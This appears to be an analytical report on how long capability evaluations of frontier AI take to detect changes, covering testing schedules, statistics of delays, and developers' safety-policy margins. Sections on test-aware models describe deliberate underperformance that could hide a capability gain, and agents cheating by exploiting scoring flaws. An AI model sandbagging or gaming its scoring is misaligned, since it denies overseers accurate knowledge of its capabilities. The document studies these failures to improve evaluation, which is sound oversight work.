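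The interval implies a standard error of about 5 points a year, compared with an extra slope of 14. By the formula above, the standard error is inversely proportional to the 1.5th power of the time since the break. In April 2026, after six months, it would have been 14 points a year, as large as the effect itself. The acceleration would have passed the usual 5% test after nine or ten months, around July 2026. This rough estimate treats the old trend as known and the new models as evenly spaced, so the real date was probably later.

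A single jump takes longer to rule out, because the evaluator must estimate the new slope from the later models alone. That doubles the standard error to about 10 points after one year, which is too large for a 14-point difference to pass the test. At a constant pace, the difference would pass after about 15 months, in January 2027. The internal models may be evidence against a single jump, as thezvi argues, but by this calculation one year of scores isn't enough to rule it out.

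METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is hard to work out AI's contribution from employees' own estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, far more than the measured doubling of progress. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the level of risk.

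This extra evidence matters because few people expected the result. Globaia reports that three months earlier, even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. With a 4% prior, an alarm from Ho and colleagues' method would be right only about 9% of the time. Much of the argument therefore depends on the interviews and the data on computing, and outsiders can't check most of that evidence.

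### An estimate close to the threshold

The estimates are almost exactly at the doubling that Anthropic's policy refers to. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, and described an overall speedup above two at the company as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

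METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report on where the company stands relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

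Benchmark scores can't show whether the ratio is above or below two. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true ratio exceeds two is roughly 40%. To tell 1.9 from 2, the evaluator would have to detect a difference of 1.5 points a year, which by the formula takes about three and a half years of models at a constant pace. A policy that requires action at a doubling therefore needs a rule for estimates near two. For example, the rule could require the developer to act unless the evidence excludes a doubling.

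Evaluations should show sooner whether the pace itself keeps rising. If it stays at twice the old rate, 2027 will bring about as much progress as two earlier years, or 30 points. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model predicts as much as four to five earlier years, or 60 to 75 points. If the pace rises evenly through the year, the two cases differ by only 2 or 3 points at the end of March and by 8 to 11 at the end of June. Epoch AI's interval for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about 4.4 points either way, so noise would hide the March difference but probably not the June one.

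### Comparing progress with a fixed baseline

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a floor of five times the baseline trend for at least three months. With this floor, evaluators don't have to search for a break in the trend. They measure progress, determine the baseline and check whether a new model breaks it.

A gradual acceleration can show up against a fixed baseline but not against a moving one. If the pace of progress grows by half every year, its ratio to the previous year's pace is always 1.5, while its ratio to the original pace passes five after four years.

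The high multiple keeps noise from causing false alarms. If two models each have the interval that Epoch AI gives for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 3.2 points. At the baseline of 16 points a year, the expected gain over three months is 4 points. A rule that raised an alarm at double the baseline would need a gain of 8 points, and would give a false alarm about 11% of the time when the pace hadn't changed. A rule at five times the baseline needs a gain of 20 points, which is five standard errors above the expected gain. However, this rule misses smaller accelerations. Even the highest of METR's estimates for Anthropic, 2.9, is far below five. And when a fivefold acceleration does occur, capability advances by 15 months' worth of progress at the old pace during the three months needed to confirm it.

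Whether the rule raises an alarm also depends on which year the baseline comes from. If growth in Epoch AI's index sped up by 90% in April 2024, to 16 points a year, it was about 8 points a year before then. The 44 points a year that Anterola and colleagues calculated for Claude Mythos Preview would be more than five times that earlier rate, so their rule would have raised an alarm with the earlier rate as its baseline.

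## What do the simulations leave out?

In the simulations, an evaluator tests on known dates, has full access to the system and learns the score the same day. Real evaluators can't count on any of these conditions, and most of the differences lengthen the detection delay. Testing timed to new releases and warnings from users shorten it. Disputed scores and models that detect when they are being tested can make the delay impossible to calculate.

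### When do real rounds take place?

Most of the calculations so far assume a fixed calendar, but developers schedule evaluations by a mix of calendar dates, releases and growth in training compute. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice, a developer does a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It also runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies itself. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or the number of people with access. The lighter tests don't have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations, so their detection probability could be low. Simulating such a schedule requires knowing which triggers the developer chose.

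In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval had run out, according to its public record of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had used the extra time to get better performance out of the model, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In the running example, six-month rounds match the 5.1-month mean delay of quarterly rounds only if each round has about a 75% chance of detecting the change. If the detection probability stays at 46%, the mean delay doubles to 10 months.

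According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic now also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. An outsider who relies on these reports waits one and a half to three months on average for the next one, even if Anthropic's staff notice a change at once.

One advantage of triggers based on training compute is that testing speeds up when development does. Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At that pace, development would use up a sixfold buffer in about 10 months, or about 5 if progress were twice as fast. At the slower pace, a developer that counted only computing power would wait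 about 20 months to test, because it would miss the gains from better algorithms. Anthropic also conceded in 2024 that its techniques couldn't confidently predict how much buffer it had.

Many evaluation rounds are tied to model releases. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers screen planned training runs, and that some skip the full assessment for models below a compute threshold unless the model is specialised, for example trained mostly on biological sequences. Above the threshold, they look for signs of a large jump in capability, such as a new architecture or a planned flagship launch. This concentrates effort where a change is most likely, but a model that turns out more capable than its developer expected may never get a thorough evaluation.

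Government institutes depend on developers to give them a model to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an institute receives a fixed version, tests it and writes a report that remains valid until the next update. If changes arrive only with releases, testing at each release removes the wait between a change and the first evaluation after it. With four rounds a year in the running example, this cuts the mean delay from 5.1 to 3.6 months.

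Evaluations also have to be frequent enough to give warning in time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that developers look for milder "precursor" abilities and assume that a round will catch them before the dangerous ones appear. Quarterly rounds with the 46% detection probability have a 71% chance of catching the precursor in time if the dangerous ability follows six months later, and a 46% chance if it follows three months later. No method can yet predict the length of this gap, so the evaluator can't know which chance applies.

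### Access before release

A developer's staff can use a new model for weeks or months before outsiders see it. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model only if the company decides that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Otherwise, outsiders may not learn of a change in the model until its release. For monitoring, the EU code gives independent evaluators access to the most capable version that the developer has put on the market, so that provision doesn't let them test a model before its release.

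Some evaluators get early access to models. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic presented it in April. But METR added the result to its public tracker only on 8 May, 38 to 68 days after the test, depending on the day in March. If time horizons double every 143 days, the best models advance by a quarter to a half of a doubling in that time. Early access shortened the delay for METR, but readers of the tracker also had to wait for publication.

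Early access helps less if it is brief. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy report by O'Brien, argues that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and access to test frontier models rigorously. Short testing periods with limited tools lower the detection probability, so the evaluators themselves take longer to detect a change.

Developers can also delay results that outsiders have already obtained. Under the EU code, if an evaluator follows the developer's disclosure procedure, the developer can delay publication for up to 30 business days, or six weeks, after learning of the findings. The limit can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would increase the risk. A six-week delay keeps readers waiting about as long as the average wait for a quarterly round.

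### How far academic papers trail the frontier

People outside the field often learn about AI capabilities from academic papers, which take longer still. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers, most published between 2022 and April 2026, that tested named language models. It used Epoch AI's capabilities index to compare the strongest model in each paper with the best model available to the public at the time of testing.

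The main difficulty was dating the tests. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Under this assumption, the median gap was 10.45 points. The table shows how much the gap depends on the assumption, and its last column converts the gap into months at the recent pace of 16 points a year.

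| Date of testing | Median gap in points | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be the day of publication | 14.84 | 11 |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier | 10.45 | 8 |
| Assumed to be 365 days earlier | 3.83 | 3 |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 | 3 |

The papers that state a date are not a random sample. About 28% of medical papers state one, compared with 5% of coding papers, and careful authors may also choose newer models. The size of the gap at the time of testing is therefore uncertain, although it stayed positive under every assumption. The first row is the most relevant for someone who reads a paper on the day it comes out, because it compares the tested model with the best one available that day. The conversion into months is probably too low for papers from before mid-2024, because the index was rising more slowly then.

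Some of the gap comes from vague labels. Many papers say only "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. When Gringras and Salahshoor chose the version by date instead, the median gap fell to 9.01 points. They also found that the gap grew by about 4 points a year. Counting only the strongest model in each paper, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common model in papers from early 2026.

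The audit measures distance from the frontier, not detection delay. A paper that tests only old models can be accurate and useful, but its results can't show a change that first appears in a new model. More than half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general, so readers may take an old model's failure as evidence that no change has occurred.

### Scores that understate ability

A system's score depends on how well the evaluator draws out its ability, a process researchers call *elicitation*. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering, or taking several answers and keeping the best. The company thought these omissions were unlikely to have made it substantially underestimate the model.

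Even a constant shortfall lengthens the delay. Suppose poor prompting lowers the log odds of success by 1 on every task, as if the tasks were harder. The rise from 30% to 45% then shows up as a rise from 14% to 23%. With 25 tasks a quarter and the same 5% limit on false alarms, each evaluation has a 35% chance of detecting the change, instead of 46%, and the mean delay grows from 5.1 months to 7. If the new ability appears only with a tool that the evaluator doesn't provide, the score doesn't change, and the delay lasts until someone supplies the tool.

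Better elicitation can cause a false alarm. If the evaluator improves the prompts between two rounds and the system stays the same, the measured success rate rises from 14% to 30%, and the alarm rule reports a change two times out of three. To check whether the prompts or the system caused a rise, the evaluator can run the old version of the system with the new prompts, if the developer still offers that version.

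How well evaluators must elicit a model's abilities depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart write that for misuse, evaluators only need to elicit more than the people who might misuse the model could. Developers can help by giving evaluators a version without safety training and letting them train it further, while giving the public only monitored access. For a system that might cause harm on its own, evaluators have to get close to the true limit of its ability, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that anyone has done so.

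Outsiders often can't tell how well a published test was set up. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, only 21% of the full texts about models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. To illustrate how much such settings could lower a score, they started from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applied nine downgrades, which brought it to 9.9%. The result is rough at best. Six of the steps are estimates, and the three based on measurements also switch to an older model, so part of the drop is a real difference in ability.

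### Models that recognise a test

The simulations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. O'Brien cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by AISI, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Recognising a test makes deliberate underperformance possible, though it doesn't by itself lower a score and may lead a model to try harder. The lower disclosure rate leaves evaluators with fewer clues that a model has recognised a test.

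A small amount of underperformance would hide the change in the running example. If the improved system failed on purpose at one in three of the tasks it could solve, its measured success rate would be 30%, exactly as before. More tasks or runs would only confirm the wrong figure. An evaluator who can't rule this out can't put an upper limit on the detection delay. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its current policy. It expects to keep meeting its own standard for sabotage risk but doesn't guarantee that it will, partly because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

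Evaluators have some ways to check whether a score understates a model's capability. The Frontier Model Forum suggests looking more closely when a model in training scores unexpectedly low, as well as when it scores unexpectedly high. This works if the evaluator can forecast the score well, because a model that was expected to improve but only matched its predecessor would then look suspicious. O'Brien recommends keeping models' written reasoning readable and giving outside evaluators access to the models' internal workings.

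### When evaluators can't agree on the score

In a simulation, every run is a success or a failure, but real agents sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators counted cheating. The estimate is lower when cheating runs count as failures than when they count as successes.

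The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or over 21 months of progress at 143 days per doubling. David Rein said that a level of 40 hours would make METR a lot more concerned. A threshold set there would be above the lowest figure and below the other two, so the date of the crossing, and therefore the delay, would depend on the scoring rule. METR considers its suite reliable only up to 16 hours, and the two higher figures exceed that, so part of the disagreement comes from the suite's ceiling.

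A dispute over a few runs can matter just as much in a small round. In the running example, the July round triggered the alarm with 13 successes against a bar of 12. If two of those successes had involved cheating and the evaluator had counted them as failures, the score would have been 11 and the alarm would have come in October at the earliest.

Either way of counting can be reasonable. A run in which an agent cheats doesn't show that it could have done the task honestly, but finding the flaw may take considerable skill. The evaluator can set the rule before the round, to avoid choosing one that suits the result, and can publish the scores under the alternative rules too. If those scores fall on different sides of the threshold, the detection time is best reported as a range.

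### Systems that change between rounds

Language models today generally don't learn from their users. Developers train, freeze, test and release each version, and changes come with the next one. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that outsiders know little about how often developers update their models. Changes from unannounced updates may go untested until the next announced release or longer.

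With *continual learning*, a model keeps adjusting its parameters while people use it, so evaluators would have no fixed version to test. Oxford's example is a coding assistant that learns from security researchers who discuss software flaws. After six months it knows more about attacks than it did when evaluators tested it, although nobody planned an update. It might also learn to recognise formal, systematic questions as tests.

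Gradual change is harder to detect than a jump. Suppose the success rate rises evenly from 30% to 45% over a year, starting just after a quarterly round. The next four rounds of 25 tasks have a 73% chance of detecting the change. If the whole rise came at the start of the year, the chance would be 91%. Frequent testing helps less if the system learns from the tests, because it may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

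Oxford's essay proposes logging what a model learns and re-evaluating it automatically once it has drifted a set distance from its tested state. Such a trigger would shorten the detection delay if drift were easy to measure, but the methods for measuring it are still immature. In January 2026, the author thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models. For now, drift is mainly a problem for systems that developers update often, like the job-interview agent that Zhang and Esposito followed.

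### Signals from outside the evaluations

People may notice a change before the next round of evaluations. Under the EU code, developers monitor their models after release, for example through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware. They must also take serious incidents into account and widen their assessment if the findings call for it, so a user report can bring the next full round forward.

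Inside a company, evidence can arrive even earlier. The Frontier Model Forum describes quick automated checks during training, such as measuring how well a model predicts scientific text. Some developers have begun building dashboards that show these measurements in real time. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and to have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. Those searches could also reveal an agent doing something nobody thought it could do, although they aren't designed to measure capability.

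Suppose that users, incidents or internal monitoring would reveal the change after 12 months on average, with the same chance in every month and independently of the tests. The mean detection delay with quarterly rounds would then fall from 5.1 to 3.6 months.

The extra signal helps most when the tests cannot detect a change. If there is a 10% chance that the suite cannot detect a change, the signal cuts the share of changes that go unnoticed for more than two years from 11% to between 1 and 2%. It would help less if users and tests tended to miss the same changes, for example because the ability appears only with tools that few people have.

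METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, which concluded that there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

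A short period without reports is weak evidence that a model lacks a new ability. At the assumed rate of one report in 12 months, a model with a new ability would go three months without a report 78% of the time. Something as conspicuous as the automation of a whole research field would probably be reported sooner, which makes METR's inference stronger than this figure suggests. A narrow ability that only a few attackers use could go unreported for much longer.

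Reports and incidents also raise false alarms. A user may mistake a lucky answer for a new skill, or notice an old ability for the first time and assume it is new. A simulation that includes these signals needs estimates of both how quickly they arrive and how often they are wrong, or it will make monitoring look better than it is. An incident may also reveal a change only after the system has done damage.

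## How should a distribution of delays be summarised for a decision?

The best summary depends on the decision, and two summaries can rank the same schedules in opposite order. In the running example, quarterly rounds of 25 tasks and half-yearly rounds of 50 both use 100 tasks a year and raise about the same number of false alarms. Quarterly rounds have a slightly shorter median delay, at 3.5 months compared with 3.7. But half-yearly rounds have a shorter mean delay, at 4.5 months compared with 5.1, and a shorter 90th percentile (the delay that only one change in ten exceeds), at 9.7 months compared with 11.5.

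### Five summaries of one curve

A *survival curve* shows the share of changes still undetected at each time after they happened. With quarterly rounds, the curve falls from 100% to 54% after three months, 29% after six and 9% after a year. It passes 50% at the median delay and 10% at the 90th percentile, and the area under it is the mean. The chance of detection within a set time is 100% minus the curve's height at that time, and the undetected share is its height at the end of the study period.

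The table gives these figures for the four schedules from the running example, with each round judged by itself and delays in months.

| Schedule | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | Detected within 3 months | Detected within 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 8 tasks | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.9 | 24% | 43% |
| Quarterly, 25 tasks | 3.5 | 5.1 | 11.5 | 46% | 71% |
| Half-yearly, 50 tasks | 3.7 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 40% | 80% |
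| Yearly, 100 tasks | 6.1 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 25% | 49% |

The ranking reverses because the quarterly and half-yearly curves cross about four months after the change. Quarterly testing has caught more changes up to that point because its first round comes sooner, but half-yearly testing has caught more after it because its rounds rarely miss a change.

The mean is a suitable summary when losses build up at a steady rate. If an undetected change costs a company $1 million a month, the expected loss is $5.1 million with quarterly rounds and $4.5 million with half-yearly ones.

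The median describes a typical case, but it is a poor basis for safety decisions because it is almost unaffected by the longest delays. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the suite can't detect the change at all. The median delay for quarterly rounds then rises only from 3.5 to 4.2 months, but the 90th percentile, previously 11.5 months, becomes infinite because the probability that the change is still undetected never falls below 10%.

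An upper percentile is useful for setting a safety margin, which must cover nearly all delays. The probability of detection within a set time is more useful when there is a fixed deadline. For example, if a dangerous ability follows a milder one after six months, an alarm that takes seven months is as useless as one that takes twenty. The share of changes that go undetected helps a developer decide whether it can rely on tests or needs safeguards that work without an alarm.

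### Leaving out the changes that nobody found

For the weaker evaluator in the threshold model of Bova and colleagues, the mean delay among detected crossings fell when testing nearly stopped one level above the threshold. The table adds two summaries that also count missed crossings. It uses the same inferred sensitivities as before and gives delays in time steps.

| Summary | Constant testing | Testing nearly runs out |
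|---|---|---|
| Mean delay, detected crossings only | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| Median over all crossings | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Average time undetected in the first five steps | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Undetected share | 8% | 41% |

The first row suggests an improvement, while the other three show a large deterioration. The median of 2.9 comes from the survival curve. After one step, e⁻⁰·⁵, or 60.7%, of crossings are still undetected. Sensitivity is only 0.1 per step from then on, so the curve reaches 50% after u further steps, where 0.607 · e^(−0.1u) = 0.5, which gives u = 1.9.

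The median over all crossings treats the delay for an undetected crossing as longer than any observed delay. As long as evaluators detect more than half of all crossings, it needs no assumption about when the rest would have been detected. The third row is a *restricted mean*. It counts each undetected crossing as a delay of five steps, the length of the study period, so it stays finite however many crossings the evaluator misses.

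The median in Bova's budget simulation also leaves out undetected crossings, so it can understate the harm done by a budget cut. A median over all simulated histories would be easy to calculate from the same output.

### When the date of the change is unknown

A simulation records the exact date of every change, but real evaluators often know only a range of dates, or only that a delay exceeded some length. Statisticians call such observations *censored*.

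Suppose the evaluator in the opening example never learns that the developer swapped the model on 10 February. If every round caught every change, the evaluator could infer from the July alarm that the change happened between the April and July rounds, so the delay up to the July round was between 0 and 91 days. Knowing only a range for the delay is called *interval censoring*, and it happens even with perfect tests because nobody observes the system between rounds.

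Imperfect tests widen the range, because the April round may have missed the change. If a change was equally likely in every quarter and the alarm is genuine, there is a 46% chance that it happened between April and July, a 25% chance that it happened between January and April, and a 29% chance that it happened before January.

The April score of 10 successes out of 25 helps to date the change. That score is about 1.5 times as likely at a success rate of 45% as at 30%, so if the change must have come in one of the last two quarters, the odds are about 61 to 39 that it came before the April round, as it did. An evaluator who assumed that the change came after 10 April, because that day's result looked ordinary, would have dated it at least 59 days too late.

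*Right censoring* occurs when observation ends before any alarm, for example because the developer withdraws the model. Suppose an evaluator reviews ten known changes. Tests caught four of them within three months. Another two were in models that developers withdrew after four months without an alarm. Of the remaining four changes, tests caught two in the seventh month and had still not caught the other two after a year.

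Counting the withdrawn models as permanent misses gives a detection rate of 60% by the end of the seventh month. Counting only the six detected changes gives 100%. The standard remedy is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which counts each change only while it could still be detected. Six of the ten changes remained undetected after three months. Of the four still under observation in the seventh month, two remained undetected at the end of it. The estimated share still undetected is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so the detection rate is 70%.

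The estimate is valid only if the reason for withdrawal is unrelated to how detectable the change was. This condition could easily fail for AI models. For example, a developer that replaces its models fastest when progress is fastest would remove the biggest changes from the record early.

### From months to capability

A delay matters more when capability is growing quickly. If the time horizon doubles every d months, a delay of t months lets it grow by a factor of

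2^(t/d).

With a four-month doubling time, a delay of six months lets the horizon grow 2.8-fold. With a seven-month doubling time, the factor is 1.8.

Because growth compounds, applying this formula to the mean delay understates the average growth. For quarterly rounds, the mean delay of 5.1 months corresponds to 2.4-fold growth, but averaging the growth factor over the whole distribution of delays gives about 6.9, because a few very long delays have very large growth factors. For half-yearly rounds, the mean delay gives 2.2 and the full distribution gives 3.2. Average growth is therefore about twice as large for quarterly rounds as for half-yearly rounds, although their mean delays differ by less than three weeks.

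The figure of 6.9 is probably too high, because it assumes that the detection probability stays at 46% while the horizon grows, and a system that kept improving on the tested tasks would become easier to detect. The figure is more realistic for a change that the suite measures poorly, because later progress adds little to the score. In either case, an evaluator who expects harm to grow with capability should compare schedules by average growth or an upper percentile.

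### How far below the threshold must the alarm sit?

To raise an alarm before a system reaches a danger threshold, an evaluator has to set the alarm level lower. Let H be the threshold, L the delay to allow for and R the time needed to respond after the successful round. The highest safe alarm level is

A = H / 2^((L + R)/d).

The table applies this to a threshold of 40 hours with a four-month doubling time. It omits the response time and assumes tests detect the crossing of the alarm level as quickly as they detect the change in the running example.

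| Delay allowed for | Margin, quarterly rounds | Alarm level | Margin, half-yearly rounds | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.8-fold | 22 hours | 1.9-fold | 21 hours |
| Mean | 2.4-fold | 17 hours | 2.2-fold | 18 hours |
| 90th percentile | 7.3-fold | 5.5 hours | 5.4-fold | 7.5 hours |

If the margin is based on the median delay, the system has a one in two chance of passing the threshold before the alarm is raised. Basing the margin on the 90th percentile reduces that chance to one in ten, but it sets the alarm level so low that Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, had already passed it in February 2026. If analysis and new safeguards take another three months, the margin for half-yearly evaluations grows to a factor of nine and the alarm level falls to 4.4 hours.

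The margin also has to cover scores that understate the system's capability. If poor prompting halves the measured horizon, the margin must double. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the company's 2024 policy, an Anthropic employee conceded that the company had significantly under-elicited its model, but argued that the model was far enough from the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low.

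### Margins that developers have stated

Anthropic's old sixfold buffer was measured in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* tentatively interprets the buffer as a set of warning tests placed at least sixfold below the level that requires stronger safeguards.

Compute and time horizons can be compared by converting both into months. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the company's example, then a delay of 9.7 months, the 90th percentile for half-yearly rounds, corresponds to 5.9-fold growth. The old buffer would have just covered that delay, with almost no time left to respond. For quarterly rounds, the 90th percentile corresponds to 8.1-fold growth, which is more than the buffer allowed.

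Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict how large a buffer it needed. The same revision called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements to a model after training.

If Anthropic had kept the sixfold buffer alongside the fourfold trigger, the buffer would have left little room for a missed round. If we count only assessments triggered by compute, the alarm would have come within the buffer 85% of the time if each round had an 80% chance of detection, and 53% of the time if each had a 46% chance. The discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also includes the objection that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due. A firm six-month maximum would have made the delay easier to estimate.

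Anthropic's current policy sets time limits on reporting. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. That period starts when the company makes the determination, so it does not limit the detection delay.

The regular Risk Reports may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. A change that happens just after this cut-off, and doesn't lead to a separate analysis, could take seven months to appear in a report even if the next assessment catches it. With a doubling time of four months, growth over those seven months would be 3.4-fold.

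The alert thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. Taken literally, this requires a margin equal to the progress made in one evaluation interval, which is enough only if every assessment succeeds. In the running example, the delay exceeds one interval 54% of the time with quarterly rounds and 20% of the time with half-yearly ones.

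The interval is also hard to predict. Google runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if their capabilities have changed materially. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, the company may raise the threshold. This avoids repeated alerts but reduces the margin. In the 40-hour example, raising the threshold from 7.5 to 15 hours would shorten the margin by four months.

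### Working backwards from a target

Suppose a developer wants a 90% chance of noticing the rise from 30% to 45% within six months. The tail formula for the delay gives the detection probability that each round needs. With half-yearly rounds, exactly one round falls within the six months, so it must succeed 90% of the time. With quarterly rounds there are two, and the chance that both miss must be at most 10%:

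(1 − p)² ≤ 0.10, so p ≥ 68%.

The remaining step is to find the smallest round that reaches this probability without raising more false alarms than before, about 0.18 a year.

| Schedule | Detection probability needed | Tasks per round | Alarm at | Tasks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly | 90% | 71 | 27 or more | 142 |
| Quarterly | 68% | 47 | 20 or more | 188 |
| Monthly | 32% | 32 | 16 or more | 384 |

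Half-yearly rounds are the cheapest because their interval matches the six-month deadline. Yearly rounds can't meet the target however large they are, since half of all changes would have no round in the following six months. A running total would reduce the number of tasks needed, especially for monthly rounds.

The evaluator in the running example can afford only 100 tasks a year, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the change by the deadline with half-yearly rounds. Paying for 42 more tasks would raise that chance to 90%, and so would a longer deadline of 9.7 months, if the developer accepted it. Lowering the bar from 20 to 18 successes out of 50 would raise the chance to 92%, but it would also raise false alarms to 0.44 a year, or one every two and a quarter years.

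If there is a 10% chance that the suite can't detect the change, the chance of detection is at most 90%, even with perfect rounds. No realistic number of tasks will raise it to 90%, so the money is better spent on a second suite.

The target can also limit how much the horizon grows before detection. An evaluator might want a 90% chance of detecting the change before the horizon has grown 2.8-fold. If the horizon doubles every four months, the deadline is six months. If it doubles every three months, the deadline is four and a half months, and the evaluator needs roughly 200 tasks a year instead of 142.

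Anterola and colleagues cite METR's count, in which 9 of 12 published safety policies set requirements for how often to evaluate. The calculations above show that frequency alone doesn't determine the delay. With quarterly rounds, the chance of detecting a change within six months is 71% with 25 tasks and 90% with 47.

### Spread within a simulation and uncertainty about its inputs

A distribution of delays from one simulation shows how much the delay varies by chance if the simulation's assumptions are correct, but not whether they are correct. With 10,000 simulated histories, the estimated 71% chance of detection within six months has a random error of only about half a percentage point. That precision is misleading if the evaluator has guessed the size of the change wrong.

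Suppose the success rate after the change is equally likely to be 40%, 45% or 50%. The table gives the results for quarterly rounds of 25 tasks with the bar at 12.

| New success rate | Detection probability per round | Detected within 6 months | 90th percentile (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | 46% | 22 |
| 45% | 46% | 71% | 11.5 |
| 50% | 66% | 88% | 6.7 |
| Equal chance of each | – | 68% | 14 |

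The last row comes from a two-layer simulation, which repeatedly draws the uncertain inputs and then a history under those inputs. The combined figure of 68% is the right one for a developer who has to choose a plan before learning more. The separate rows are useful for deciding what to study. Here, moving the new success rate five percentage points either way changes the 90th percentile by a factor of more than three, so it would be worth finding out which size of change is most likely.

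Inputs that depend on each other should be drawn together. If progress speeds up, the horizon doubles faster and the suite becomes outdated sooner, so long delays tend to coincide with rapid growth. Drawing the doubling time and the detection probability separately would understate how often this happens and make the safety margin too small.

For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that accounts for uncertainty in its inputs. Experts would estimate how much an AI system improves an attacker's chances at each stage, with a range for each estimate, and a simulation would combine the ranges. The trigger would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated improvements exceeded a preset limit, such as a doubling. It could therefore apply while the central estimate was still below the limit, and would apply sooner if the experts' ranges were wider. Nobody can use it yet because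 the stage-by-stage estimates it requires don't exist.
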